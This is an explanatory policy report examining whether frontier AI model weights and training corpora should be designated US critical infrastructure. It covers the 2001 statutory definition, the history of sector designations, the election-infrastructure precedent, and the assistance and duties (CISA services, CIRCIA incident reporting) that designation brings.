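# Should model weights and training corpora be designated critical infrastructure?

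## What are model weights, training corpora and critical infrastructure?

Governments keep lists of critical infrastructure, the systems a country cannot do without for long, such as power grids, water supply and payment networks. Designation officially places an industry, a company or a single facility under a protective regime, which brings government help and sometimes duties. In 2026 at least two American policy groups asked Washington to extend designation to artificial intelligence. One wanted to cover data centres, and the other wanted to cover trained models as well. Whether that makes sense depends partly on what an AI model physically consists of, and partly on a definition that Congress wrote in October 2001, after the September 11 attacks.

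### Model weights

Today's chatbots and coding agents run on neural networks, which are programs that turn an input, such as a question, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are the numbers the program multiplies by. They start as random values. During training, software gives the network many examples, measures the error in each prediction, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. After enough rounds, the weights encode what the model can do. AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025), a state law on the most advanced AI models, defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs.

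A model's size on disk is simply the number of weights times the bytes that each one takes up. Take a model with one trillion weights:

- at one byte each, 1,000,000,000,000 × 1 = one trillion bytes, or 1 terabyte;
- at two bytes each, 1,000,000,000,000 × 2 = two trillion bytes, or 2 terabytes.

Two bytes per weight is a common format. Engineers can reduce this to one byte by rounding the numbers more coarsely, which loses some accuracy. Either way, the whole model fits on a portable drive the size of a pack of cards, and a connection of one gigabit per second could carry the two-byte version in about four and a half hours.

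Making that file costs far more. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cites estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now several generations old. If a two-terabyte model cost $100 million to train, that would be $50,000 per gigabyte.

RAND says the size of frontier models helps defenders because large transfers are easier to notice, and two terabytes is still a lot to smuggle out of a closely monitored network. A model's architecture, meaning its structure before training, is compact enough for an engineer to memorize. In a later study, RAND drew the same contrast between weights and algorithmic insights, the know-how behind good training runs. A developer can keep weights on a few secured servers, but know-how spreads through documents, conversations and people's memories.

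To run model weights, a user also needs the architecture, supporting software and chips. A bill that Senator Mark Warner proposed in July 2026 would require developers to hand over all of the software along with the weights for government testing. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists configuration files, runtimes (the programs that execute a model) and software libraries. These requirements are modest obstacles for a thief. RAND put the computing cost of using a model like GPT-4 at under half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words), and noted that an attacker might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. RAND's main reason for focusing on guarding the weights is that anyone who wants the model without stealing it has to pay for the whole training process again.

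### Frontier models and open-weight models

The debate is about protecting the weights of frontier models, which RAND defines as those that match or exceed the most advanced models at the time of their development. This definition is relative, so a frontier model may be ordinary a year later. Nobody proposes to protect every set of weights, because most are small or out of date.

Legislators have tried different definitions of the models they want to cover. California defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later rounds of training by the same developer. Developers can calculate this in advance, but a fixed threshold covers more and more models as computing gets cheaper, so the law also requires a yearly review of the definition. Warner's bill would instead cover a model that performs highly, or that someone could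 modify to perform highly, on tasks that pose serious risks to national security, the economy or public health. This definition tracks the danger more closely, but somebody has to design the tests and keep them current.

Some developers release their models' trained parameters, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) describes these models as open-weight. Anyone can download the file, run it and alter it, and the developer cannot recall it. RAND leaves such models out of its security advice, because there is no point in guarding one copy of a file that thousands of people already have. A leak has much the same effect as a release. By RAND's count in 2024, a leading model had already leaked beyond recall once, and perhaps twice.

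### Training corpora and compute

A training corpus is the text, images, code or other data from which a model learns. Corpora are larger than the resulting models, though not enormously so. RAND repeats a rumour that GPT-4's training data exceeded ten terabytes, five times the size of the two-terabyte file calculated above. The difference in ownership matters more. Developers often scrape training data from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators, so RAND considers the data less under a developer's exclusive control than the weights. A rival can collect much of the same data, but could get another company's weights only through theft or a leak.

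AI compute means the chips and data centres that train and run models. RAND estimated that GPT-4 required thousands of GPU-years. A GPU-year is one graphics processor working for a year, so ten thousand processors running for six months would supply five thousand GPU-years. Spending has grown a great deal since then. More than $500 billion went into new American AI data centres in roughly the year to June 2026, according to *Securing the Stack* (2026), a report on defending data centres by the American Security Project, a think tank.

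The corpus, the compute and the weights depend on one another in a fixed order. A developer assembles the corpus, spends compute to turn it into weights, and then spends more compute every time somebody uses the model. Losing one of them therefore has different effects at different moments:

- If the corpus disappears after training, the finished model goes on working, but its maker cannot repeat or improve the training until it has rebuilt the data.
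- If the weights disappear and a backup exists, restoring them is a matter of copying a file. Without a backup, the developer must train again from the corpus, at something like the original cost.
- If the compute goes down, the weights sit idle until the developer finds capacity elsewhere.

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) point out in *Load-Bearing* that data centres require power, water and telecommunications, while the operators of those networks increasingly use AI to run them. An outage in a data centre could therefore in principle disrupt these networks, and vice versa.

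### The American definition of critical infrastructure

Congress defined critical infrastructure in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001. The definition, in *Critical infrastructures protection* (42 U.S.C. § 5195c), covers systems and assets, "whether physical or virtual", that the country cannot afford to lose. The test is whether their "incapacity or destruction" would do "debilitating" harm to national security, the economy, or public health or safety.

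The phrase "physical or virtual" disposes of one doubt straight away. A file can be critical infrastructure, at least in principle.

"Incapacity or destruction" covers only harms that deprive the country of the use of something. Hackers who switch off a power station cause incapacity, and a fire that levels it causes destruction. A spy who copies a file causes neither, because the original still works. This is the source of much of the difficulty over model weights.

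The statute does not define "debilitating" or attach a number to it. The nearest guide is a passage a few lines earlier, which makes it national policy that disruptions to critical infrastructure be "rare, brief, geographically limited in effect, manageable, and minimally detrimental". A debilitating failure would presumably be long, widespread and hard to contain. The damage must also reach the nation's security, economy, health or safety, so the ruin of one firm, however valuable, would not be enough. Officials needed a firmer test to apply the word, and the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes how the Department of Homeland Security came to judge individual assets against thresholds for deaths, economic loss, the length of mass evacuations and effects on national security.

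The Congressional Research Service, Congress's research staff, describes the definition as asset-centred and consequence-based. Under it, particular assets are critical because of what would follow from their loss, regardless of their price or the harm somebody could do with them. Federal practice has since added a second approach, which starts from functions such as electricity supply and tries to build in enough redundancy that no single component matters very much. The two approaches can give different answers for AI. A hospital might depend heavily on having some capable model but hardly at all on any particular one, provided that it can switch.

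### Assets, companies and sectors

Calls to "designate AI" can mean designation at any of several levels.

An asset is a single thing, such as a dam, a port, a data centre or, conceivably, the weights of one named model. The American federal government keeps a classified list of assets whose loss would have catastrophic national or regional effects. A sector is a whole group of industries, such as energy or financial services, with a lead agency. American policy recognises sixteen sectors, and each includes many organisations whose individual failure would have little effect on the country. A company can also be designated, whatever it runs. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) coordinates American policy on critical infrastructure. In CyberScoop's August 2026 news report *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, Matt Hayden, a former assistant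 secretary of homeland security, said that a programme launched that summer lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors.

The choice between designating individual assets, companies or a whole sector matters more for AI than for dams. A dam lasts for decades, but the best AI models are soon replaced, so a list of individual weights would need constant revision. Designating a developer would cover its successive models but miss the chip makers and cloud providers it relies on. Designating the sector would cover all of them, along with many small firms. The broadest current proposal, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone* (2026), defines the AI sector as everything whose primary purpose is to develop, train, deploy or operate AI systems. Its long inventory includes model weights alongside everything from chip design to the platforms that deliver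 AI to customers. Weights would be covered as part of an industry, without any official having to decide that a particular file was vital to the nation.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists use these headings to classify harms to information, and they help show which concern a given proposal would address.

Confidentiality means that only authorized people can see something. If a clerk posts a patient's medical record online, the patient is harmed even though the record hasn't changed. For a frontier AI developer, the equivalent is the theft of model weights.

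Integrity means that information stays correct, for example that the balance on a bank customer's screen matches the money in the account. An attacker could breach an AI system's integrity by altering the weights, or by planting material in the training corpus that makes the finished model misbehave, which is called data poisoning. Such damage can be hard to see. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns of compromised systems that appear to perform well while malicious code spreads through whatever depends on them.

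Availability means that a service works when people need it. For AI, this depends mostly on compute, and the American Security Project calls it "continuity of compute".

These aims can conflict. A secret file is safest on a machine with no outside connection, but customers expect commercial models to be online at all hours, and RAND treats that as a serious constraint on how far a developer can isolate its weights. RAND's study covers only theft, copying and mimicry, which are threats to confidentiality, while the American Security Project is mainly concerned with outages. The statutory words "incapacity or destruction" fit an outage best and a quiet theft least, though they can be read to include corruption severe enough to make a system unusable.

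### The question in December 2026

No government appears to have designated model weights or training corpora as critical infrastructure in their own right, though the firm evidence comes only from the United States. Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote in August 2026 that AI had no formal recognition as critical infrastructure, and asked the president to create a sector for it that would include weights and compute. In June, the American Security Project had asked for a seventeenth sector made up of AI data centres, which have no designation of their own and fall under several existing sectors with different lead agencies. A particular data centre might already be on the classified list of assets without the public knowing. In Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft from June, contained a section on a report about the security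 of model weights and data centres, which falls well short of designation. Some people with experience of the system still expect designation to come. Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's National Risk Management Center and co-wrote *Load-Bearing*, told CyberScoop he thought companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic would eventually receive the status, as would data centre operators. Hayden expected it to cover at least the frontier models, possibly through an existing sector such as information technology.

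## How did the United States decide what counts as critical?

In 2001, Congress defined critical infrastructure by how vital it is, without naming industries, and left presidents and their officials to decide which parts of the economy qualified. In a report to the president, the Department of Homeland Security (2021) counted at least twelve changes to the list of sectors since 1996, at least six of which also moved responsibilities between agencies. The present sixteen sectors are the result of those decisions, and adding a seventeenth for AI would take another such decision or an act of Congress.

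### Before September 11

The Congressional Research Service traces the idea of critical infrastructure to British and American military theorists between the world wars, who thought that bombing an enemy's industry might be a relatively easy way to win a war. During the Second World War, Allied planners looked for the plants whose loss would cripple the Axis war economy. They had trouble identifying them, and even when bombers hit the chosen targets, the wider economy often adapted. American officials later faced the same problem in defending their own country. They could guard a list of vital places or build systems that would keep working after losing a few of them.

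President Clinton began the modern policy with a 1996 order, issued after the Oklahoma City bombing, that named eight vital infrastructures, including telecommunications, electrical power and banking. He also set up a commission, which reported the next year on the dangers of bombs, including weapons of mass destruction, and of attacks on computers.

In 1998 Clinton followed it with Presidential Decision Directive 63 (PDD-63), which covered systems "essential to the minimum operations of the economy and government". Such a directive instructs federal agencies, so it can reorganise the government's work without a vote in Congress, but it does not by itself impose duties on private companies. Clinton gave each sector a lead agency, such as the Treasury for banking and the Department of Commerce for information and communications. He told the government to eliminate any significant vulnerability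 within five years and to avoid new regulation as far as possible. Private companies owned much of what he wanted to protect, so the plan depended on their volunteering.

In December 2000 the Gilmore Commission, a panel on terrorism set up by Congress, found that agencies had only partly carried out the directive. The White House official in charge had broad responsibilities but no budget authority. The new information sharing and analysis centres, industry bodies that warn their members about threats, were "still embryonic".

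The attacks of September 2001 changed the politics, and within weeks Congress put a definition into law. It kept much of PDD-63's outlook but changed the test. Clinton's officials had defined critical systems as those the economy and government needed to function at a minimum level. Under the statute, the test is how much harm the loss of a system would cause, and harm to public health and safety counts as well. Later presidents have redrawn the sectors several times, but all of them have had to work from the same definition.

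### Lists of assets

President George W. Bush replaced Clinton's directive in December 2003 with Homeland Security Presidential Directive 7 (HSPD-7). By then Congress had created the Department of Homeland Security, which took over the coordinating job and the lead role in many sectors. The administration's budget request for protecting critical infrastructure rose from $2.6 billion for 2002 to $12.2 billion for 2004.

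HSPD-7 required agencies to identify critical infrastructure, rank it, and protect it against deliberate efforts to "destroy, incapacitate, or exploit" it. "Exploit" goes further than the statute, which covers only incapacity and destruction. Stealing a file and using it is arguably a way of exploiting it. But the directive used the word to describe what agencies should protect critical infrastructure against, and it did not change the test for what counts as critical. It therefore gives only modest support to the argument that model weights should be designated because thieves might want them.

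Bush's directive also let the secretary of homeland security create sectors. The department first used this power in 2008, when it added critical manufacturing, which covers companies that make parts and equipment for other essential industries. But the early database of individual assets soon filled up with places of doubtful national importance.

### From assets to functions

Hurricane Katrina exposed a different weakness in August 2005. The policy was designed around deliberate attacks, and it was of little help when the levees around New Orleans failed. The following year, an advisory task force told the department that its approach was "brittle" because nobody could protect every possible target and attackers would find ways around the defences. It called for more attention to resilience, the ability to absorb damage and recover.

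A later accident shows why it helps to start with functions rather than assets. In January 2019, on the coldest day of the year, a fire broke out at a small gas pumping station in rural Michigan. The governor asked residents to turn down their thermostats to keep the gas distribution system from collapsing, and carmakers temporarily stopped production. Officials ranking assets by size could easily have overlooked the station. Officials who started with the function of keeping homes heated in a cold spell would have asked how much spare capacity the network had if any one station failed. If they then added enough capacity, no single station would be critical.

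President Obama adopted this way of thinking in Presidential Policy Directive 21 (PPD-21), which replaced HSPD-7 in February 2013. He asked for infrastructure that could withstand and recover from "all hazards", including natural ones, and dropped the specific orders to identify and list assets. He also merged national monuments into government facilities and postal services into transportation, which left sixteen sectors.

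The Department of Homeland Security alone leads eight of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors: chemicals, commercial facilities, communications, critical manufacturing, dams, emergency services, information technology, and nuclear (reactors, materials and waste). It shares government facilities with the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings, and transportation with the Department of Transportation. Other departments and agencies lead the remaining six. The Department of Defense leads the defence industrial base, the Department of Energy leads energy, the Treasury leads financial services, and the Environmental Protection Agency leads water. The Department of Health and Human Services leads health care and shares food and agriculture with the Department of Agriculture.

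CISA took the functional approach further in 2019 with a set of 55 National Critical Functions, grouped under connect, distribute, manage and supply. It defined them as functions so vital that their "disruption, corruption, or dysfunction" would have a debilitating effect on the country. Corruption is a useful addition for thinking about AI because it covers a system that still runs but gives wrong or malicious results, as a model trained on poisoned data might. However, CISA uses the functions to analyse risk, and listing a function does not designate anything as critical infrastructure. The functions also cut across sectors, so an AI service could be very important to several of them without belonging to a sector of its own.

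### The partial return in 2024

President Biden replaced Obama's directive with National Security Memorandum 22 (NSM-22) on April 30, 2024. He kept its definition of critical infrastructure, sixteen sectors, lead agencies and all-hazards approach. The main change was a renewed focus on particular assets and the organisations that run them. The Congressional Research Service's *The 2024 National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (2024) likens this focus to Bush-era policies and notes that the memorandum does not mention the National Critical Functions.

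NSM-22 also called for a list of Systemically Important Entities, meaning organisations whose disruption could cause cascading failures across the country. Biden told the director of CISA to draw it up using the lead agencies' lists of priority assets. Under a 2013 Obama order, the Department of Homeland Security had kept a similar yearly list of infrastructure where a cyber incident could have catastrophic regional or national effects. NSM-22 did not prescribe standard measurements for choosing priority assets or set a deadline for the list of entities.

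Presidents from Clinton onward relied mostly on voluntary partnership, until Biden directed agencies with regulatory powers, in NSM-22, to use them to set minimum security requirements.

The return to a focus on assets was only partial, because agencies still had to plan for dependencies between sectors. An AI developer with a very large market share might well have qualified for the new list, even if no single set of its weights was vital.

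### Who can add a sector

For years the process was loose. Under Obama's directive, the secretary of homeland security could approve a change to the sectors after consulting the president's homeland security adviser. Congress made the arrangement more formal in the defence authorisation act for 2021, which amended the Homeland Security Act. The steps now run as follows:

1. The secretary reviews the list of sectors and their lead agencies at least every five years, in consultation with the director of CISA and the heads of the lead agencies.
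2. The secretary recommends changes to the president. These can include a new sector, a new subsector (a named group within a sector) or a different lead agency.
3. The president decides whether to make them.

Congress can also create a sector by passing a law, though it has mostly left the list to the executive branch. A president could therefore create an AI sector without a vote in Congress, and a later president could remove it just as easily. Obama, for example, turned the monuments and postal sectors into subsectors.

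Section 9002(b) of the 2021 act required the first review within 180 days, by the end of June 2021, but the Department of Homeland Security dated its report November 12. CISA had gathered views from the lead agencies in regular calls that spring and through an online platform. It found that neither law nor formal federal policy defined a "sector" and that officials had no agreed definition of a "subsector". It also found no settled criteria or timetable for changing either. The department's working definition of a sector, a logical collection of assets that provide a common function, came from a 2013 planning document.

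CISA proposed judging candidate sectors by questions such as whether existing arrangements already manage the risks and whether the industry would benefit from a formal partnership with the government. The department also urged general restraint because the United States already had well above the average number of sectors in a 2018 international survey, and too many could split up work that agencies should do together. But it conceded that risks change faster than sector structures do.

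The next review would have been due in November 2026, five years after that first report and during the debate over AI.

### Space and the bioeconomy

The 2021 review put forward space and the bioeconomy as candidates for new sectors. Space meant satellites and the systems that launch and control them, and the bioeconomy meant the part of the economy that makes products through biotechnology. Space companies had founded their own information sharing centre in 2019, and some of them wanted space to become a sector. Members of Congress introduced bills to create a space sector in each of the next two Congresses.

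The department recommended only that officials evaluate each sector against CISA's new criteria and, if designation was justified, look for a suitable lead agency. Biden endorsed the report's recommendations in a letter to congressional leaders. Then, in April 2024, he issued NSM-22, which kept the same sixteen sectors. The Congressional Research Service noted that there were no new sectors but reported no reason from the administration.

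The department's earlier reasoning suggests why neither field became its own sector. Existing sectors already cover much of both fields. Satellite communications fall under the communications sector, and drug manufacturing falls under health care. A new sector would also have needed a lead agency with the staff and authority to run it, and the 2021 review had found that the existing lead agencies lacked consistent resources and guidance. This is an inference, and officials may have had other reasons, including disagreement about which agency should lead.

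The effort to make space a critical infrastructure sector is the closest precedent for AI, and it isn't encouraging for people who want a new sector. Space had an organised industry, supporters in Congress and a favourable mention in an official review, but two and a half years later it still had no sector. AI faces the same objection about overlap, because the information technology sector already includes hardware makers, software developers and service providers.

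### Election infrastructure

The one addition between 2013 and the 2021 act came much faster. On January 6, 2017, two weeks before leaving office, Secretary of Homeland Security Jeh Johnson designated election infrastructure as a subsector of the government facilities sector. The designation covered polling places, voting machines, voter registration databases and the sites where officials store equipment and count votes.

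Johnson acted because Russian hackers had probed state election systems during the 2016 campaign and had broken into Illinois's voter registration database. On the day of the announcement, American intelligence agencies published their assessment that Russia had tried to influence the election. Johnson wanted election offices to have lasting priority for the department's cybersecurity help, which they had until then received ad hoc.

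Many of the state and local officials Johnson meant to help did not want the designation. States and counties run elections, and their officials feared that Washington would use security to take control. Johnson acknowledged their opposition in his announcement and insisted that designation did not mean federal regulation or a federal takeover. Brian Kemp, then Georgia's secretary of state, was among the loudest critics. In February 2017 the National Association of Secretaries of State, whose members are the chief election officials in most states, passed a resolution against the designation, but the new administration kept it.

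Election offices did get practical help. CISA offered them cybersecurity services, posted election security advisers to work with them, and inspected the physical security of polling places. Officials got help responding to incidents and briefings on threats, some of them classified. They also had a council for meeting with federal agencies and an elections information sharing centre. In February 2025, while the department was reviewing CISA's election work, the association that had opposed the designation wrote to the secretary of homeland security to praise all of this. Eight years of help had evidently overcome much of its original objection.

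On March 6, 2025, the administration nonetheless cancelled that year's federal funding for the elections centre and its parent organisation, which serves state and local governments generally. The parent lost half of its operating budget for the rest of the fiscal year. A week later the department abolished the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, the legal framework that had let companies and officials in every sector hold confidential discussions. It abolished an advisory board on the safety and security of AI at the same time.

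Congress had not settled the matter a year later. The Congressional Research Service reported in March 2026, eight months before the November elections, that Senate appropriators had recommended money for the election advisers and the centre, while the House committee's report contained no such recommendation. The House had passed a spending bill, but the Senate had not acted on it.

Election offices lost this support even though election infrastructure was still a designated subsector. Johnson's decision had put them in line for federal help, but each year's help depended on an administration willing to spend the money. An AI developer that accepted designation in exchange for threat briefings and security assessments would face the same risk.

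### Is NSM-22 still in force?

On March 18, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14239, which calls for state and local governments to take a larger part in preparing for disasters and attacks. He ordered his national security adviser to review NSM-22 and related policies within 180 days and recommend what to revise, rescind or replace. The order also moves policy from an "all-hazards" to a "risk-informed" approach. It doesn't explain in detail how the two differ, and officials preparing for all hazards already weigh how likely and damaging each one would be.

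The national resilience strategy was due in June 2025, the recommendations on September 14, and a national register of risks in December. As of February 2026, the Congressional Research Service could find no public copy of the strategy or the register, and could not tell whether the adviser had submitted the recommendations.

Later evidence suggests that the memorandum, NSM-22, is under review but still formally in effect. *The Directive That Vanished While Everyone Kept Filing the Paperwork* (2026), a Bureaucracy Times blog post, describes a footnote in a September 28, 2026, report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. According to the post, the footnote records that NSM-22 "was under review" as of August and no longer available on the White House's public website. Removing a document from a website does not revoke it, and in July GAO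 was still citing NSM-22 as one basis for the role of the National Cyber Director, the White House official who coordinates cybersecurity rules.

The list of sectors has not changed either. GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026) names the same sixteen, and GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026), a November 19 report on food and agriculture, still counts sixteen. This is weaker evidence that NSM-22 is still in effect, since the list dates from 2013 and could outlast the memorandum.

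NSM-22 does not appear to have a published replacement, although that may be changing. On November 26, 2026, the White House published *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026), which announces a coordinated effort to modernise federal systems. Separately from the directive, the administration is replacing the advisory council that it abolished in 2025. *DHS proposes new critical infrastructure security framework* (Geller, 2026) reported in July on DHS's proposed successor, which earlier press reports had called the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience, or ANCHOR.

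If Trump revokes NSM-22, much of the system will remain because Congress wrote it into law. The 2001 definition, the duties of the lead agencies and the review of sectors every five years would all stand. The requirement to list Systemically Important Entities could be dropped more easily because it rests on the memorandum. Such a list would be one of the simplest ways to single out a few large AI developers without creating a sector for the whole industry.

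## What does a US designation give, and what does it require?

When the federal government recognises an industry as a critical infrastructure sector, it commits to helping that industry, and companies in the sector take on almost no duties as a result. The obligations people often associate with critical infrastructure, such as compulsory security standards for power companies, come from separate laws Congress wrote for particular industries. The information technology sector already includes software developers and service providers, so a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic can arguably claim sector status today and receive most of the help while taking on very few obligations.

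### Help from the lead agency

Every sector has a lead agency, and for information technology that is CISA. The defence authorisation act for 2021 sets out what lead agencies must do. CISA's *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* describes the agency's role as supporting risk management in its sectors, assessing their risks, and sharing information on physical and cyber threats. These duties fall on the agency. Companies do not have to register, and nobody inspects them when they join. The Congressional Research Service describes the members of a sector as "self-identified", so in practice a firm joins by deciding that it belongs and taking part.

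Members can ask CISA for free services, which have included vulnerability scanning, intrusion monitoring, threat tracking and self-assessment tools. CISA's regional offices send advisers on cybersecurity and physical security. CyberScoop also lists help with responding to incidents and keeping operations going, and access to Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation, a programme that federal agencies use to monitor their own networks.

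A frontier developer can afford better scanning than the free service CISA offers, but tailored threat intelligence, which CyberScoop also lists, is harder to buy because some of it comes from the intelligence agencies. A warning that a particular foreign intelligence service was trying to recruit a developer's staff could be more useful than any software. In NSM-22, Biden told the director of national intelligence to produce guidance on timely notification of specific and credible threats to critical infrastructure.

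Designation also affects how agencies divide their attention. Hayden, the former homeland security official, told CyberScoop that it marks an industry as part of a function that the population and the economy depend on. However, the sixteen sectors already include shops, hotels and entertainment venues, so membership alone does not make a company a high priority.

This help depends on CISA having the staff to provide it. News outlets reported in spring 2025 that the agency might eventually lose up to a third of its workforce through departures, and that September state officials complained of less support from its regional offices. Geller (2026), in *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*, reported that the agency was about to rebuild some of its staff.

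One form of help is a warning from CISA to the owner of an at-risk critical system connected to the internet. Since 2021, CISA has been able to subpoena internet service providers for subscriber information when it needs to identify that owner.

The label can also gain legal force when another government adopts it. In March 2020, CISA published guidelines on which critical infrastructure workers should be exempt from pandemic closures. The guidelines were advisory, but some states made them binding by writing them into their own rules. Labour groups and local authorities contested some exemptions that companies claimed, and state and local officials had to settle the disputes.

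### Protection for shared information

Companies often hesitate to tell the government about a break-in because the details might reach competitors, journalists or lawyers. Two laws are meant to reduce this reluctance.

Under the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002, CISA's Protected Critical Infrastructure Information Program can shield companies' voluntary submissions from public disclosure. The submissions must concern the security of critical infrastructure, so a developer reporting an attempted theft of its weights would want to know beforehand that CISA regarded the affected systems as critical. Formally designating AI as a critical infrastructure sector would make that easier to establish.

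The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats with the government or with each other under the law's rules. This protection covers private companies generally, so an AI developer has it regardless of sector. It may lapse after December 11, 2026, when a temporary extension expires. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that banks, utilities and other industries have asked Congress to extend it through 2035. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) attributes the Senate deadlock over renewal to Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the homeland security committee and insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech.

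Companies also lost their legal framework for confidential talks with officials when the administration abolished the advisory council in 2025. In September 2026, CISA was still setting up a replacement.

### Why sector status binds almost nobody

Under the partnership model that Clinton began, owners and operators are ultimately responsible for assessing and reducing the risks to their own assets. CISA can advise them, but it has few powers to overrule them. Its binding operational directives, which might order the repair of a software flaw, apply only to federal agencies.

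The chemical industry shows that designation and regulation are separate. CISA ran a compulsory programme, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, to keep terrorists from exploiting chemical plants. The programme's legal authority expired in July 2023. The House voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but one senator's objection blocked the bill in the Senate. Chemicals remained a critical infrastructure sector, but CISA's inspectors could now offer plants only voluntary help, and the agency's budget request for 2026 proposed eliminating their jobs.

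In NSM-22, President Biden called for minimum security requirements, but he could only tell agencies to use powers they already had or ask Congress for more. Freshfields' *New Federal Policy Creates Path Forward for Mandatory Requirements* (2024) points out that the Department of Homeland Security would need other regulators to impose requirements on the sectors it leads. For information technology, it suggests bringing in the Department of Commerce, among others. Lead agencies and CISA had until January 25, 2025, five days after President Trump took office, to review their powers and identify the gaps. Crowell & Moring's *Changes to Critical Infrastructure Requirements* (2025), published three days after that deadline, called it unclear whether the memorandum's requirements would continue.

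### Binding rules for particular industries

Federal cybersecurity rules are numerous but unevenly spread across critical infrastructure sectors. A GAO review counted 117 regulations, administered by 37 agencies, in nine sectors, according to the law firm Wiley's *GAO Confirms Cyber Reporting Burdens as CIRCIA Rules Loom*. GAO apparently counted none in the other seven.

Electricity has some of the strictest. Companies once followed the industry's reliability standards voluntarily. After the blackout of August 2003 cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, Congress made such standards compulsory in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. The system now works in three steps:

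1. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, an industry body, drafts standards, including a set on cyber and physical security.
2. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them or sends them back.
3. Both can penalise violations. The 2005 act allowed fines of up to $1 million a day for each one, a ceiling that has since risen with inflation.

The security standards sort control systems by how badly their failure would affect the grid, and companies must do more to protect the systems with the greatest impact. The standards apply to a company because of its role in the bulk-power system, meaning the large generators and high-voltage lines that supply local networks, regardless of its sector status. An AI developer that only buys electricity has traditionally been outside them. But the law covers users of the bulk-power system as well as its owners and operators, which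 leaves some room to bring in very large data centres.

The Secretary of Energy also has emergency powers over the grid under a 2015 law, 16 U.S.C. § 824o-1. The president must first declare a grid security emergency, which can arise from a cyberattack, a physical attack, an electromagnetic pulse or a solar storm that disturbs the earth's magnetic field. The secretary may then order measures to protect or restore the grid, without a hearing if necessary. The orders last up to 15 days, and the secretary can renew them.

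This law has its own definition of critical electric infrastructure, which covers parts of the bulk-power system whose loss would "negatively affect" security, the economy or public health. That is a lower bar than the "debilitating impact" in the 2001 definition. The Congressional Research Service says the secretary has full discretion in applying this definition during a declared emergency. An emergency order under the law could affect an AI company by changing who gets power. A developer's membership in the information technology sector doesn't give CISA a similar power to order it to switch off a model or keep one running.

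### Incident reports under CIRCIA

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) comes closest to imposing a duty based on sector membership. Once CISA's rule under the act takes effect, covered organisations will have to report a qualifying cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. For now, only federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026).

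CISA's proposed rule, published in April 2024, applied to organisations across all sixteen sectors. Each would decide which sector best matched its work, and would then have to report if it exceeded a size threshold based on revenue or number of employees. CISA reasoned that attackers are more likely to target large organisations and that attacks on them are likely to do more damage. Smaller firms could still be covered under criteria for their sector, which in information technology included supplying certain products to the federal government.

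The proposal would probably cover a large AI developer on size alone, and perhaps also as a federal supplier. It might not cover a young laboratory with valuable weights but few staff and little revenue. In either case, CISA would not have to decide whether the weights were critical infrastructure. The Congressional Research Service explains that the proposal aimed to reduce risk across whole sectors, so it could cover a company even if none of its systems met the 2001 definition.

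The 2022 act covers incidents that cause a substantial loss of confidentiality, as well as of integrity or availability, so a serious theft of weights over a network could be reportable even if the original file still worked. If a company failed to report, CISA could ask it for information, then issue a subpoena, and finally refer the matter to the attorney general, who could go to court. The duty is only to report, so a company with poor security would still comply if it reported each break-in on time.

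Congress defined the sectors the act covers by reference to Obama's 2013 directive, so the reporting duty might not automatically apply to a new seventeenth sector for AI. The legal basis for applying it to developers would be stronger if they belonged to the existing information technology sector.

CISA has repeatedly missed its deadlines for finishing the rule. The act required a final version by October 2025. CISA moved its target to May 2026 and planned public meetings for March and April, but called them off because the Department of Homeland Security's funding had lapsed, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules* (2026). It held the meetings in June. By then it had also missed the May target and was aiming for September, Bureaucracy Times reports.

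On October 1, 2026, CISA sent the final rule to the White House budget office for review, and Mascellino found it still pending on November 10. There is no sign that CISA has published it since. These reviews are normally limited to 90 days, which would end on December 30, but the government can extend them.

The text is not public. Many comments on the proposal asked CISA to narrow its scope, reduce the burden and align it with other federal reporting rules. Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026) says it is unclear how much CISA changed the proposal in response. The published criteria are therefore only a guide to which AI companies will have to report.

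### Heavier sentences for attackers

In 2002, Congress told the United States Sentencing Commission, which writes guidelines for federal judges, to provide longer sentences for computer crimes that significantly disrupt critical infrastructure or are meant to. Judges apply the guidelines' own definition of critical infrastructure case by case, and prosecutors do not need to show that the victim belonged to a designated sector or appeared on a list. An attacker who shut down a widely used AI service might therefore already face a longer sentence.

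Those words would be harder to apply to someone who copied weights and left the service running, because Congress wrote about interference and disruption. Creating an AI sector would not change that, although it might help a prosecutor argue that the service was vital.

### Systemically Important Entities

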